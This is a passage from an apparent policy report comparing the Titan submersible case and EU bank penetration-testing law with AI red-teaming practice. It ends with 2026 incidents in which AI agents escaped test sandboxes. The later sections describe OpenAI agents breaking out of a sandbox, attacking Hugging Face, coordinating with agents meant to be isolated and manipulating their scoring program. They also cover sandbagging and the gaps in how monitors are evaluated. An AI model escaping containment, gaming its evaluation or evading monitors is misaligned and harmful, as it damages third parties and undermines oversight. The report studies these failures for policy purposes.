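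Its point about operators' mistakes was also partly true. On one expedition Rush had the front dome fastened with 4 bolts instead of 18 to save time, and the dome fell off as a ship hauled Titan aboard. A certificate for the hull would not have prevented that. But the five people died because the hull failed, and classification societies check hull strength more closely than anything else.

The stronger explanation for the disaster is that the code was sound but did not bind OceanGate. It is also true that the code could not assess a new design in time, since no society could have approved Titan quickly. But even without approval, the code's ordinary requirements, such as independent witnesses and repeated pressure tests, would probably have exposed the weakness before any customer went aboard, and nobody made OceanGate wait for those tests. NTSB investigators later found long gaps in the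 glue in pieces that OceanGate had trimmed from the ends of the second hull before that hull's first dive.

### Rules that nobody enforced

The government could have made OceanGate delay its dives. The U.S. Coast Guard considers that the law already required an inspection, because an American company owned Titan and used it to carry people for money. OceanGate never asked for one. An employee who served in the Coast Guard Reserve warned Rush in 2017 that the planned Titanic dives would be illegal. The employee later testified that Rush talked of registering the craft in the Bahamas and said he would "buy a congressman" if the Coast Guard confronted him.

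OceanGate passed off commercial trips in its earlier submersibles as science, as the Carpenters Union had feared diving employers would do. It obtained research designations and called its customers "citizen scientists," and later "mission specialists." When the Coast Guard's Miami office limited one craft to students of oceanography, the company went back to San Francisco, where officials had been more accommodating. It did not apply for any designation for Titan. In 2019 it asked about registering Titan in the Bahamas, but dropped the idea after learning that the country required classification, and Titan sailed without a flag.

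Some of the government's rules were also outdated. The 1993 circular still exempted submersibles with six or fewer passengers from inspection, although Congress had changed that within months of the circular's publication. Coast Guard policy also limited inspected passenger submersibles to depths of 150 feet (about 45 meters), roughly as deep as rescue divers can go. That policy would have barred even a fully classed craft from taking paying passengers to the Titanic. Industry leaders told Coast Guard investigators that the limit discouraged lawful operators and may have tempted others to evade the rules.

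### Recommendations and changes since

The Coast Guard's investigators called the deaths preventable. They mainly blamed OceanGate's design, testing and maintenance, along with a workplace where people feared being fired for raising concerns. The NTSB identified inadequate engineering as the probable cause, and weak regulations and voluntary guidance as contributing factors.

Both bodies recommended making more of the code compulsory. The Coast Guard's investigators would require submersibles that Americans build, own or operate to meet a recognized classification society's standards if they carry anyone other than the owner. They would also end research designations for submersibles. The NTSB wanted a panel of experts to study the industry first, with regulations to follow. Studying the industry first has an advantage, because a law that simply adopts today's classification rules would also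 adopt their gaps. The Coast Guard's investigators addressed this problem by asking for a clear process for certifying new designs and for staff with the expertise to judge them.

These recommendations do not change the law by themselves. The Coast Guard reported in 2025 that OSHA now forwards every complaint under the seamen's law to a Coast Guard address that duty staff monitor. In Canada, where Titan's expeditions set out, the transport department published a bulletin in April 2026 on requirements for passenger submersibles. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169*, published later that year, called the bulletin a step in the right direction but noted that such bulletins are not enforceable. The IMO guidelines were still not part of any international convention.

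The Canadian board recommended making those guidelines compulsory for any crewed submersible that is registered in Canada, dives in Canadian waters or works with a Canadian support ship. The last condition would have covered Titan, which was not registered in any country and dived outside Canadian waters, but went to the wreck site behind a Canadian ship.

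## Attack tests on banks: an industry practice that became law

The European Union had already made a method of attack testing for banks compulsory while officials in the United States and Canada were still considering whether to make submersible standards compulsory. In a penetration test, an organization hires people to break into its computers so that it can fix weaknesses before criminals find them. Banks run the most demanding of these tests on live systems, where a mistake could stop payments or expose the account details of customers who do not know a test is under way. The nearest equivalent in AI is a dangerous-capability evaluation in which a model carries out the attack.

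### From a professional code to a legal duty

CREST, a membership body for cybersecurity companies, requires its members to follow codes of conduct and sets examinations for individual penetration testers. These codes are closer to a peer-developed code than anything else that later contributed to European law.

In 2014 the Bank of England introduced CBEST, a scheme for testing the most important British financial firms. According to Vigilance Security Magazine's *Bank of England works with CREST to deliver cyber security framework*, CREST helped the Bank, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority develop it, and it was the first such scheme led by a central bank. Regulators may ask a firm to take a test as part of normal supervision or after an incident, and a firm may also volunteer, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*.

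CBEST testing companies must belong to CREST, but the regulator has reviewed CREST's codes and added requirements for finance. Under the Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide*, a bank must tell CREST if testers manipulate the results. Testers must tell the regulator if the bank tries to improve its result, for example by keeping a weak system out of the test or tipping off its security staff. The testers' duty addresses a conflict of interest, since the bank chooses and pays them. But testers who report a bank risk losing it as a client, and the guide does not remove that pressure.

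The European Central Bank (ECB) published a similar framework, TIBER-EU (threat intelligence-based ethical red teaming), in 2018. National authorities could choose whether to adopt it. Like the NIH Guidelines, CBEST and TIBER-EU were hybrids, since public bodies issued them but drew on practitioners' methods.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, adopted in December 2022, made this kind of testing a legal duty. Article 26 requires selected financial firms to undergo a threat-led penetration test at least every three years, in which testers imitate the criminals or hostile governments most likely to attack that firm. The article also required the EU's financial supervisors to draft the detailed rules "in accordance with the TIBER-EU framework" and with the ECB's agreement.

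Lawmakers explained in the preamble why they did not leave testing to voluntary schemes. National rules differed, so a bank working in several countries might have to pay for similar tests more than once. Lawmakers also thought it unlikely that other parts of the financial industry would take up testing on a meaningful scale by themselves, though this was a prediction and not a measured result. Springlex's *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022) reproduces these passages.

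The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), a technical standard that took effect on July 8, 2025. It closely copies TIBER-EU's method but does not incorporate the framework by reference. A bank may still use TIBER-EU, but only where the framework is consistent with the act and the standard. The ECB therefore cannot change a bank's legal duties by editing its own framework.

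The central banks have instead had to fit the framework to the law. On February 11, 2025, two days before the Commission adopted the standard, the ECB and the euro countries' central banks revised TIBER-EU to match it, as the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework updated to align with DORA* (2025) announced. That November, the ECB adopted the revised framework for the compulsory tests of the large banks it supervises, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB issues TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide* (2025).

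### One test from start to finish

A compulsory test begins when the authority notifies the bank. Within three months the bank must name the employee who will lead the test and give the test a code name. That employee heads a control team, which the bank keeps as small as possible. The bank's security staff, known as the blue team, do not know about the test, because knowing would make them more alert than usual.

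**Scoping.** Within six months of the notice, the bank must submit a document that lists all its critical functions, such as payments, and explains why it has included each one in the test or left it out. For each function included, the document names the computer systems involved and the "flags," or objectives the attackers will try to reach, such as the ability to create a false payment. The bank's board and the authority must both approve it. In Britain the regulator proposes which services to test, so a bank has less opportunity to leave out its weak points.

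The control team must also assess what could go wrong, including the effects on other firms and on financial stability. If the authority finds the assessment or the safeguards inadequate, the team has to revise them before the attack starts.

**Threat intelligence.** An outside company then spends about four weeks studying the bank as an attacker would. It looks for leaked passwords, web addresses that resemble the bank's own, and revealing posts by employees. It proposes attack scenarios based on what it finds, and the leader of the control team chooses at least three. Only one of these may be based on a possible future threat rather than a known one. The authority must approve the company's report, which has to include scenarios for disrupting a service, corrupting data and stealing confidential information.

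The testers write an attack plan that lists the techniques they may and may not use and sets ethical limits on deceiving employees. They need approval from both the control team and the authority before they can begin.

The testers attack the live systems for at least 12 weeks and report every week to the control team and the authority's test managers. If they get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up," such as a login, so they can try the next stage. Real attackers may have months to prepare and can ignore the law, so a test without this help could make a bank look safer than it is. If an employee notices the intrusion, the control team proposes a way to continue the test in secret and keeps the bank's response from escalating.

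**Stop conditions.** The testers may not destroy equipment without authorization, make uncontrolled changes to data, deliberately interrupt a critical function or add systems outside the agreed scope. They must have kill switches tied to the scope and dates of the test. The leader of the control team may suspend the test in exceptional circumstances that threaten data, equipment or services at the bank or elsewhere in the financial sector. If the test cannot otherwise continue, the authority may let the testers finish it in limited cooperation with the defenders.

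The leader who can suspend the test knows the systems and has good reason to avoid an outage. But the standard gives no threshold at which the leader must suspend it, so much depends on that person's judgment and on the plan. A useful CBEST technique for the most dangerous scenarios is that testers can stop once they reach a position from which they could do serious damage.

**The joint review.** When the attack ends, the control team tells the defenders what happened. The attackers have four weeks to write their report. Within ten weeks of the attack, the defenders write their own, matching each step of the attack to whatever they find in their records. The two groups then review the attack together and examine what the attackers did not have time to try.

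Once the authority has accepted both reports, the bank has eight weeks to submit a summary and a repair plan. For every weakness, the plan must give the underlying cause, the proposed fix, the staff responsible and the risk of leaving it unfixed. The authority then attests that the test met the legal requirements, and other EU authorities can recognize that attestation.

An attestation confirms only that the test was done properly, so even a bank that the testers broke into easily can receive one. Certificates under Responsible Care had a similar limit, but in the bank tests the authority follows the work from the start and also sees the repair plan.

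The deadlines add up to about 14 months: six months for scoping, four weeks of intelligence work, 12 weeks of attack, ten weeks for the joint review and eight for the repair plan. That doesn't count the authority's approvals or the repairs. CBEST tests take 9 to 12 months on average, and the repairs can take another 6 to 12 months or longer. That pace may suit a bank, whose main systems change gradually, better than an AI developer that releases several models a year.

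### What the law added

The EU decides which firms must test mainly by size and importance. The duty covers clearing houses, central securities depositories, banks that regulators class as systemically important, payment firms that handle more than €150 billion a year, and the largest exchanges and insurers. An authority can excuse a firm if a test is not justified, and can add firms not on the list.

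The law also requires an outside test team to have a manager with at least five years' experience of penetration testing and red teaming, and at least two more testers with two years each. Their company must supply five references from earlier work. It must also carry insurance that covers misconduct as well as negligence, so a bank may be compensated if the testers cause damage. The company that gathers the intelligence may not help defend the same bank at the same time. If one company supplies both the intelligence and the testers, it must keep the two groups separate.

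The act mentions professional codes only in Article 27, which requires testers either to hold a certificate from an accreditation body in an EU country or to "adhere to formal codes of conduct or ethical frameworks." The article does not name a code or set minimum contents for one. The Bank of England, by contrast, examined CREST's codes before relying on them. The vague wording matters less than it might, because the authority can stop a bank from hiring testers who do not meet the other requirements.

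| Part of the test | Earlier practice | EU law |
|---|---|---|
| Testers' conduct | CREST wrote codes and examined testers | Testers must have a certificate or follow a formal code |
| Stages of the test | Central banks set them out in CBEST and TIBER-EU | Similar stages, with deadlines and official approvals |
| Firms that test | British regulators asked particular firms; other countries could adopt TIBER-EU | Selected firms must test at least every three years |
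| Attackers | CBEST requires an outside company | Large banks must hire outsiders; other firms may use their own staff under conditions |
| Suppliers | Under CBEST, the firm arranges for them to take part | Contracts for critical functions must oblige suppliers to cooperate |

The rules on in-house testers are a compromise. Employees know the bank's systems and may cost less, but they may hesitate to embarrass their colleagues. Banks large enough for direct ECB supervision must therefore use outside testers. Other firms need the authority's permission to use their own. An in-house team must have a leader and at least two other members, all of whom have worked for the firm or its group for the past 12 months, and an outside company must still supply the intelligence. Every third test requires outside testers. A mixed team counts as in-house, so adding an outsider to the firm's own team does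 not meet this requirement.

The standard also strongly encourages authorities not to let their test managers supervise the same bank during the test. Bank employees will probably speak more openly to someone who is not also judging the bank. The protection is only partial, because the supervisor later receives the findings and the repair plan.

### Findings, accidents and cost

Britain publishes some results. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025) covers 13 tests, in which attackers used 469 tactics successfully, about 36 per test. Many of the weaknesses were ordinary. Firms had not updated their software, employees kept passwords in spreadsheets, and help desks did not properly check who was calling. Some firms had not separated their most important systems from the rest of the network.

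These results show that the tests find real problems even at firms with strong reasons to take security seriously. They do not show how easy the firms were to break into, because the report omits the number of failed attempts and the number of tests in which attackers reached a critical system. They also do not show that CBEST has failed to improve security since 2014, because different firms may take the test each year, and a firm that fixed its old weaknesses may have new ones.

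Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences* quotes a critic who calls CBEST tests "limited point in time assessments" and recommends adding continuous automated checks. This is a fair criticism of any test that happens once every few years. The Bank of England also worries that banks that hire the same testers each time will get the same methods. It strongly encourages them to change testing companies, and regulators will ask those that do not to explain why.

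There is much less information about accidents. The European Commission acknowledges that a test may crash or damage important systems, or lose, change or disclose data. But the Bank's report describes only what testers found, not whether any of the 13 tests disrupted a service. Even if none did, the risk of an accident could still be as high as about one in five per test, by the same calculation as for Titan's 13 dives to the Titanic.

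Lawmakers expected only a small share of financial firms to bear the cost of the tests, but the preamble to the act gives no figure for that cost. Britain introduced a complementary scheme, STAR-FS, in 2024 to bring similar testing to a wider range of firms.

The EU's standard also allows for a shortage of qualified testers. In exceptional cases, a bank may hire people who lack some of the required experience or references, if it records how it will control the extra risk and the authority does not object. It is not yet clear how often banks will need this exception. The experience requirements could make a shortage worse, because new testing companies cannot easily get five references without having been hired before. Demand is also likely to rise as the law brings these tests to more countries. In Poland, *Threat-led penetration testing (TLPT)* (Mroczka and Piekutowski, 2026) describes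 them as a new approach.

### Permission and its limits

A tester and a criminal may use the same stolen password and software. The legal difference is that the tester has the consent of whoever controls the computer. In Britain, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to access a computer knowing that the access is unauthorized. The Bank of England therefore tells testers to make sure they have permission to attack every system in scope, and a CBEST test cannot go ahead until the bank has confirmed the contracts are in place.

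Testers who follow a professional code still need this permission. CREST members have no exemption like the scientific divers' that would let them break into a computer without consent. The regulator's approval of a test does not replace that consent either.

A signed authorization covers only the systems that the signer has the right to open to testing. Suppose that a tester finds a connection from the bank to another company's network and follows it. The bank cannot consent on that company's behalf, even if a real criminal would have taken the same route. If the tester honestly believed that the network belonged to the bank, the intrusion may not be a crime under the British act, because the offense requires knowing that the access is unauthorized, but the other company's network has still been entered without its consent. The written scope therefore has to list particular systems. For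 the same reason, several AI tests in 2026 that reached systems without their owners' consent raised a question of authorization as well as a technical problem.

Banks increasingly depend on outside suppliers, such as cloud companies, so a realistic test often has to include them. Under the EU's act, a bank's contracts for critical functions must oblige the supplier to take part and cooperate in these tests. If a test could harm a supplier's customers outside the financial sector, the supplier may hire the testers itself and let several banks share one test, with one of the banks in charge. The banks remain fully responsible for the test's effects.

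The bank and its suppliers consent to the test, but many others who could be hurt by a mistake do not. They include the bank's customers, who can't be told in advance without spoiling the test's secrecy. The law protects them indirectly by requiring a risk assessment, limiting what testers may do, and requiring a public authority to approve the plan.

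## AI red teaming: what companies wrote and whether they followed it

European law specifies how often a large bank must test its defenses, who may carry out the simulated attacks and who approves the plan, but frontier AI developers decide most of these matters themselves. They have published a good deal about how they test, but most of it describes common practice that no company is bound to follow.

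### How a developer tests a model

*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, the trade association of leading AI developers, describes the usual method. Testing begins with a threat model, which sets out who might misuse the AI model and how. Specialists turn a broad fear, such as biological weapons, into specific scenarios, for example one in which a person with no laboratory training tries to grow a dangerous virus. They then look for bottlenecks, the steps at which that person would probably fail without help.

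The test that requires the fewest resources compares the new model with an older one that the developer already considers safe to release. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology questions, the developer may stop there. Otherwise, testers check whether the model can help someone past a bottleneck, for example by correcting mistakes in virology experiments as well as an expert could. To test hacking, they often set puzzles in which the model must break into a practice system. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that these puzzles capture only some aspects of a real attack.

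The most demanding tests simulate a large part of the scenario. Novices attempt a safe version of the laboratory work, some with the model and some without, and testers compare their success rates. Such trials need many participants. Suppose that 5 of 25 novices succeed without the model and 10 of 25 succeed with it. The model seems to raise the success rate by 20 percentage points, but the uncertainty is large:

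standard error = √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 25 + 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 25) = 0.13

The 95 percent confidence interval for the effect runs from a 5-point fall to a 45-point rise. Two companies could make opposite decisions based on this result if one wanted proof of danger and the other wanted proof of safety.

Red teamers also attack the model's safeguards, both by hand and with software. A model may refuse a harmful question at first but answer it after several innocent-looking follow-ups. To find such failures automatically, one AI model can play the user and adapt its questions to the answers, while another judges the replies. According to Business Standard, an Anthropic paper recommends testing whole conversations this way, but warns that AI judges can overlook harmful details or favor models from their own company.

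A low score on a dangerous task may only mean that the model refused to do it. Developers therefore keep versions with weaker safety training, and sometimes train them further in the dangerous skill, as a determined attacker might. Testers must also consider whether the model is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming.

Finally, the developer compares the results with a threshold it set in advance, such as the ability to give people with basic technical training significant help in making a biological weapon. If the model crosses the threshold, the developer adds safeguards, tests them, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The same company usually sets the threshold, runs most of the tests, and makes the decision, although the Frontier Model Forum recommends some separation between the people who test a model and those who build it.

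### What the industry has written

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024. They promised that their own staff and independent experts would red-team every major new model above a certain level of capability. The testers were to check whether a model could help with weapons or hacking, control physical systems or copy itself, and whether it posed social risks such as bias. The commitments did not specify how much testing was enough, and their red-teaming provisions did not address containment.

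The companies said they intended to keep these commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force, so the commitments were meant to be temporary rather than a permanent substitute for law. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) recounts this history and scores how well the companies kept their commitments.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum in the same month as the first commitments. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum focuses mainly on advanced cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, according to its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025). Its *Publications* page lists 18 issue briefs and 5 technical reports published from October 2023 to July 2026, including "What is Red Teaming?" (October 2023).

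The Frontier Model Forum describes its work as identifying best practices, supporting research and helping organizations share information. That description does not include inspecting or grading its members, the practices that gave INPO much of its influence over nuclear plants. The Forum's reports also don't require a particular method, since "any methodology that rigorously links evidence to safety conclusions may be equally valid."

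In mid-2025 the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page named only the four founders plus Amazon and Meta. The list did not include companies such as xAI in the United States, Mistral in France and Zhipu in China, which had signed a similar set of commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

Each member has also written its own safety framework, which describes which capabilities the company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework. By February 2026, every member's framework identified advanced cyber threats as a key risk, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). These frameworks are AI's closest equivalent to the safety manual of a scientific diving program, but each company writes its own, and no law like OSHA's exemption specifies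 who must control it.

The most precise shared document covers only how companies report certain tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), lists the details outsiders need to judge a company's results on sets of chemical and biological test questions. These include whether the company tested the model with its safeguards on or off, how many times it ran the test, and what result would have changed its conclusion. Most of its authors work at research organizations outside the industry, though the 23 experts they consulted included people at frontier AI companies. STREAM does not cover expert red teaming or trials with novices, and a company can satisfy it by fully reporting a poor test.

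| Step | Shared written material | What each company chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing threats | Broad categories, such as biological weapons and hacking | The scenarios and the experts who write them |
| Testing | Descriptions of common methods | Which tests to run, and how hard to push the model |
| Setting thresholds | General advice | The capability that requires action |
| Reporting | STREAM, for some chemical and biological tests | Whether to use it, and what to publish |
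| Using outside assessors | Descriptions of the roles they can play | Who takes part, when, and with how much access |
| Releasing the model | Advice on who should be accountable | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |

In its August 2025 report on third-party assessments, the Frontier Model Forum acknowledged that the field lacked technical standards for testing frontier capabilities. It said this could make results from different assessors hard to compare.

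### Did companies keep their promises?

Wang and colleagues divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders red-team its models. They searched what each company had published up to the end of 2024 and gave a point only if they found sufficient evidence. Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team discussed the rest.

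The companies scored 53 percent on average. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, and Apple came last with 13. The average for the red-teaming commitment was only 35 percent. Seven of the 16 companies showed that they did red teaming with their own staff, and eight showed that they used outsiders. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their tests covered all the listed risks.

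Companies did even worse on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. The average was 17 or 23 percent, depending on which of the paper's inconsistent scores for Palantir is used. Watermarking, which means marking AI-made images and sound so they can be traced, had the highest average, 92 percent. But half the companies did not develop models that produced images or sound, so they received full marks by default.

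These scores measure published evidence, so they can make companies look worse than they are. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. A company may have had an excellent red team without reporting it, and it has good reason not to describe in detail how it guards its model weights. The scores can also be too generous, because a company could earn the point for outside red teaming even if the testers found serious problems or had too little time to look for them. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether the commitments had changed anyone's behavior, because the companies did not say what they would have done without them.

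The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, with an average of 74 percent. The other companies averaged about 41 percent. This does not show that membership makes a company safer, since the Forum looks for companies with "a proven commitment to AI safety and security". Its members are also large companies or specialist AI developers, which have more staff to write reports. In Responsible Care, by contrast, dirtier chemical companies were more likely to join. Here the problem for an industry code is that the companies that most need to improve are outside it.

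Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, looked more closely at three of the stronger performers, comparing safety reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM criteria. Of the 23 criteria they counted, 16 were partly met by at least one report and seven were met by none. For example, no report gave a sample question from its tests or stated exactly what result would have proved its conclusions wrong.

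The three companies had published their reports before STREAM existed, so the study does not measure whether they broke a standard. It does show how much test results can depend on details that readers rarely see. OpenAI gave o3 a set of virology questions in a form that asked for one correct answer. The model scored 59 percent, the same as its predecessor, o1, which suggested no increase in danger. The test's creators later used the harder form they recommended, which required every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 percent while o1 scored 35. Someone who read only OpenAI's report would have missed this difference. Nothing suggests that OpenAI was hiding it, since the company had disclosed the form it used and the creators had not yet published their recommendation.

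Gemini's report lacked a comparison with human experts. When Reed and colleagues made one using other published work, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and may have equaled them on the rest. The comparison is imperfect because the humans took a harder version of one test.

### Pressure on red teams

Public documents contain little about what happens when a red team finds something that could delay a product. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) reports answers from 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work at technology companies, universities and government projects. Eleven said testing came after the software was built, and four said it sometimes came just before release. A serious problem found that late is expensive to fix because part of the product may have to be rebuilt.

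Some red teamers felt pressure to find fewer weaknesses. On the fifth day of one test, a manager hinted to a red teamer that the defenders should win, because it "would avoid a lot of potential trouble later on." Another team got into a weather forecasting system and paused its sensors. Leaders eventually ordered the team to stop its attacks, although the defenders had no way to fix the weakness.

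Red teamers also had little standing. One project had six junior testers facing seventeen senior engineers, and another team consisted entirely of part-time interns. More than half of those interviewed had less than a year of red-teaming experience. None of them would have qualified to lead a test under the EU's bank-testing rules, and few could have joined one.

An engineer at an online retailer said the company responded to regulation by aiming to be the second worst on AI safety, because regulators might notice the worst. This is rational when a regulator punishes only the worst offenders, and a voluntary code would do little to change the company's aim. Other participants spent their time checking whether a model would repeat words from an official list, and ignored harms that were not on it.

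Ren and colleagues recruited participants through social networks and personal referrals, and five were university researchers. Most of the testing concerned offensive or misleading content, not dangerous capabilities, and the study does not describe testing at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. But the pressures come from deadlines and from testing one's own employer's product, and testers at frontier developers face both. The EU restricts banks' use of in-house testers for a similar reason.

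### Rules that their authors can change

In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. A new version, in force since February 24, 2026, dropped the pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new policy relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

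A serious argument for the change is that if one developer stops and its rivals carry on, a less careful company may produce the dangerous model almost as soon. But this argument also supports a rule that binds all developers at once, and a single company's policy cannot do that.

Codes have to be open to revision, but the reason for a change matters. NIH relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA mostly because of evidence that the hazard was smaller than people had feared. Anthropic's new condition instead depends on the position of its competitors, which doesn't affect how dangerous a model is, and Anthropic didn't need anyone's permission to add it.

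A code can also be too vague to bind the company that wrote it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped internal use of a model built for long tasks after the model got around its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to confine it. Several weeks before the disclosure, OpenAI had restored limited access with a new monitoring system.

OpenAI said it replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The new system caught considerably more of the misbehavior than before, and OpenAI judged everything the system missed to be low in severity. The company had deliberately made the first version cautious, and it reported no serious escapes since access resumed.

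Critics complained that OpenAI had not published the standard it used to decide that its system caught enough misbehavior. Nobody outside the company could tell what share the system had to catch, or whether OpenAI chose that figure before or after seeing the results. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework leaves a similar gap for more dangerous models. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, but OpenAI also decides what that standard requires.

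The Frontier Model Forum warns that detailed documents about safeguards could help people defeat them. That is a good reason to withhold the list of cases a monitor misses, but a weaker one for withholding the minimum detection rate. Publishing that rate would reveal very little to an attacker and would let outsiders check whether the company had met its own target.

### Letting outsiders in

One remedy is to let an independent evaluator see what the public cannot. The Frontier Model Forum says such evaluators can check the company's own tests, run different tests of their choosing, or supply expertise the company lacks. In all three roles, the company decides when to call them in and how much to show them. The Forum says in its report that outside assessments complement internal ones and do not replace them.

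Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want to go much further. They argue that transparency alone will not produce justified trust, because many important details are properly confidential and take an expert to interpret. Auditors should therefore examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, and have access to training processes, decision records and staff. The proposal has four levels of assurance:

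- Level 1 corresponds to the best current practice and would be the baseline for frontier AI.
- Level 2 gives auditors more confidential information and makes them less dependent on the company's statements. The most advanced developers should aim for it soon.
- Levels 3 and 4 would leave progressively less to trust. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither level is feasible yet.

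Evaluators usually get access through individual contracts, and the developer can influence the timing and scope of the tests and what the evaluators publish. Brundage and colleagues propose standardizing the terms, making auditors disclose their financial ties, and requiring a waiting period before people move between a developer and its auditor. They also want new ways to pay auditors so that they don't depend on the companies they judge. Some of Brundage's coauthors work at organizations that already test AI models, which would probably get more work if companies adopted the plan.

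The chemical industry's experience is a reason for caution. Outside certification of Responsible Care brought no measurable benefit, perhaps because companies had designed the procedures that auditors checked. The AI proposal is meant to avoid this by letting auditors choose their own measures and criteria, but it has no track record yet.

Researchers who attack a model without the company's invitation may break its terms of use, and some fear being sued. Wang and colleagues found that eight of the 16 companies had published no evidence of rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses in their AI systems. Brundage and colleagues propose protecting good-faith researchers and auditors from legal action if they follow established best practices. This conditional exemption would be much like the one for scientific divers, but it would need an agreed set of practices.

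### What carries over from security testing

Much of the method used to test banks also suits AI. Both kinds of test begin with a realistic attacker and need written limits and a way to stop. Both also save time by helping the testers. A bank's control team may give them a login, and an AI developer may give them a model that does not refuse requests.

The results are harder to interpret for AI. When a bank closes a security hole, testers can check that the same route no longer works. But a language model may answer the same question differently each time, and a new wording may get past training that blocked the old one. If red teamers make 1,000 attempts to extract forbidden instructions and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be 0.3 percent by the rule of three, or 3,000 successes in a million attempts. That calculation also assumes that the public will try the same sorts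 of things as the testers, whereas a determined attacker will look for something the testers missed.

AI test results also go out of date quickly. Users keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release, so the Frontier Model Forum suggests leaving a safety margin or treating a result as valid only for a limited time.

The two tests also differ in who can fix the problems they find. A bank that learns how attackers got in can fix its own systems, but a developer cannot fix the ordinary company networks that its model can break into. It can restrict the model, limit who uses it or warn the people at risk, but their safety then depends partly on what they do themselves.

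Containment is the largest difference between bank tests and AI hacking tests. The attacker in a bank test is a person who has read the list of permitted targets, works for an insured company and can phone the control team when a connection leads somewhere unexpected. In an AI hacking test, the attacker is the model being tested. The Anthropic paper that Business Standard describes recommends restricted environments and real-time monitoring for such tests. Those safeguards have to work even if the model ignores its instructions, and in several tests in 2026 they failed.

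## The 2026 incidents: AI safety tests that reached outside systems

In 2026, several hacking tests of AI models reached computers whose owners had no part in the tests. The testers had deliberately weakened the models' safeguards, so only containment protected outsiders, and it failed in three ways. At OpenAI, AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own) broke through a barrier. In tests built by Irregular, a company that developers hire to assess their models, a misconfiguration left an internet connection open. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had connected its test to the internet on purpose.

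A stronger barrier might have helped OpenAI. Irregular needed to check that its barrier was closed, and AISI needed to ask whether its test should be online.

### The barrier that OpenAI's agents broke

In early July OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had reduced their safeguards against hacking and confined them to a sandbox without direct internet access. Around July 9 the models found a previously unknown flaw in the sandbox, used it to escape, and reached the internet through OpenAI's systems. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, held the answers to the test, and they attacked it from July 11 to 13. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call this the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved organization by themselves from start to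 finish.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack. OpenAI first found evidence of the escape on July 18 or 19, nine or ten days after it happened, and announced on July 21 that its models were responsible. According to a commentary in SC Media, Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the agents, and the attack reached four accounts at four other services. Covino and colleagues add that restrictions on commercial AI models hampered Hugging Face's defense, which means the attacking agents had fewer restrictions than the AI tools available to Hugging Face.

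Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two independent organizations, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports their findings that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that about 700 joined the attack. Ajeya Cotra of METR told Axios, in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, that after finding the answers, the agents went on to study and manipulate the program that would score them. She compared them to students who steal an answer key and then try to swap out the surveillance footage.

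The investigation focused on July 7 to 13, although OpenAI has said its staff saw signs of agents breaking out of test environments as early as May. The researchers could not read everything in six days, so they relied heavily on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the attack. They do not believe that agent deceived them, but they cannot confirm this. They also found that 7 percent of the transcripts they examined were spoofed.

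Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that OpenAI found its agents were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the ordinary ChatGPT setup. This should reassure ChatGPT users, but it is less reassuring for people whose computers a test might reach, because testers deliberately leave out parts of that setup.

### A connection left open by mistake

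On July 23, prompted by OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. It disclosed them on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, hacking puzzles in which the model must retrieve a hidden piece of data. Irregular ran the test environment. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other, and the connection was open.

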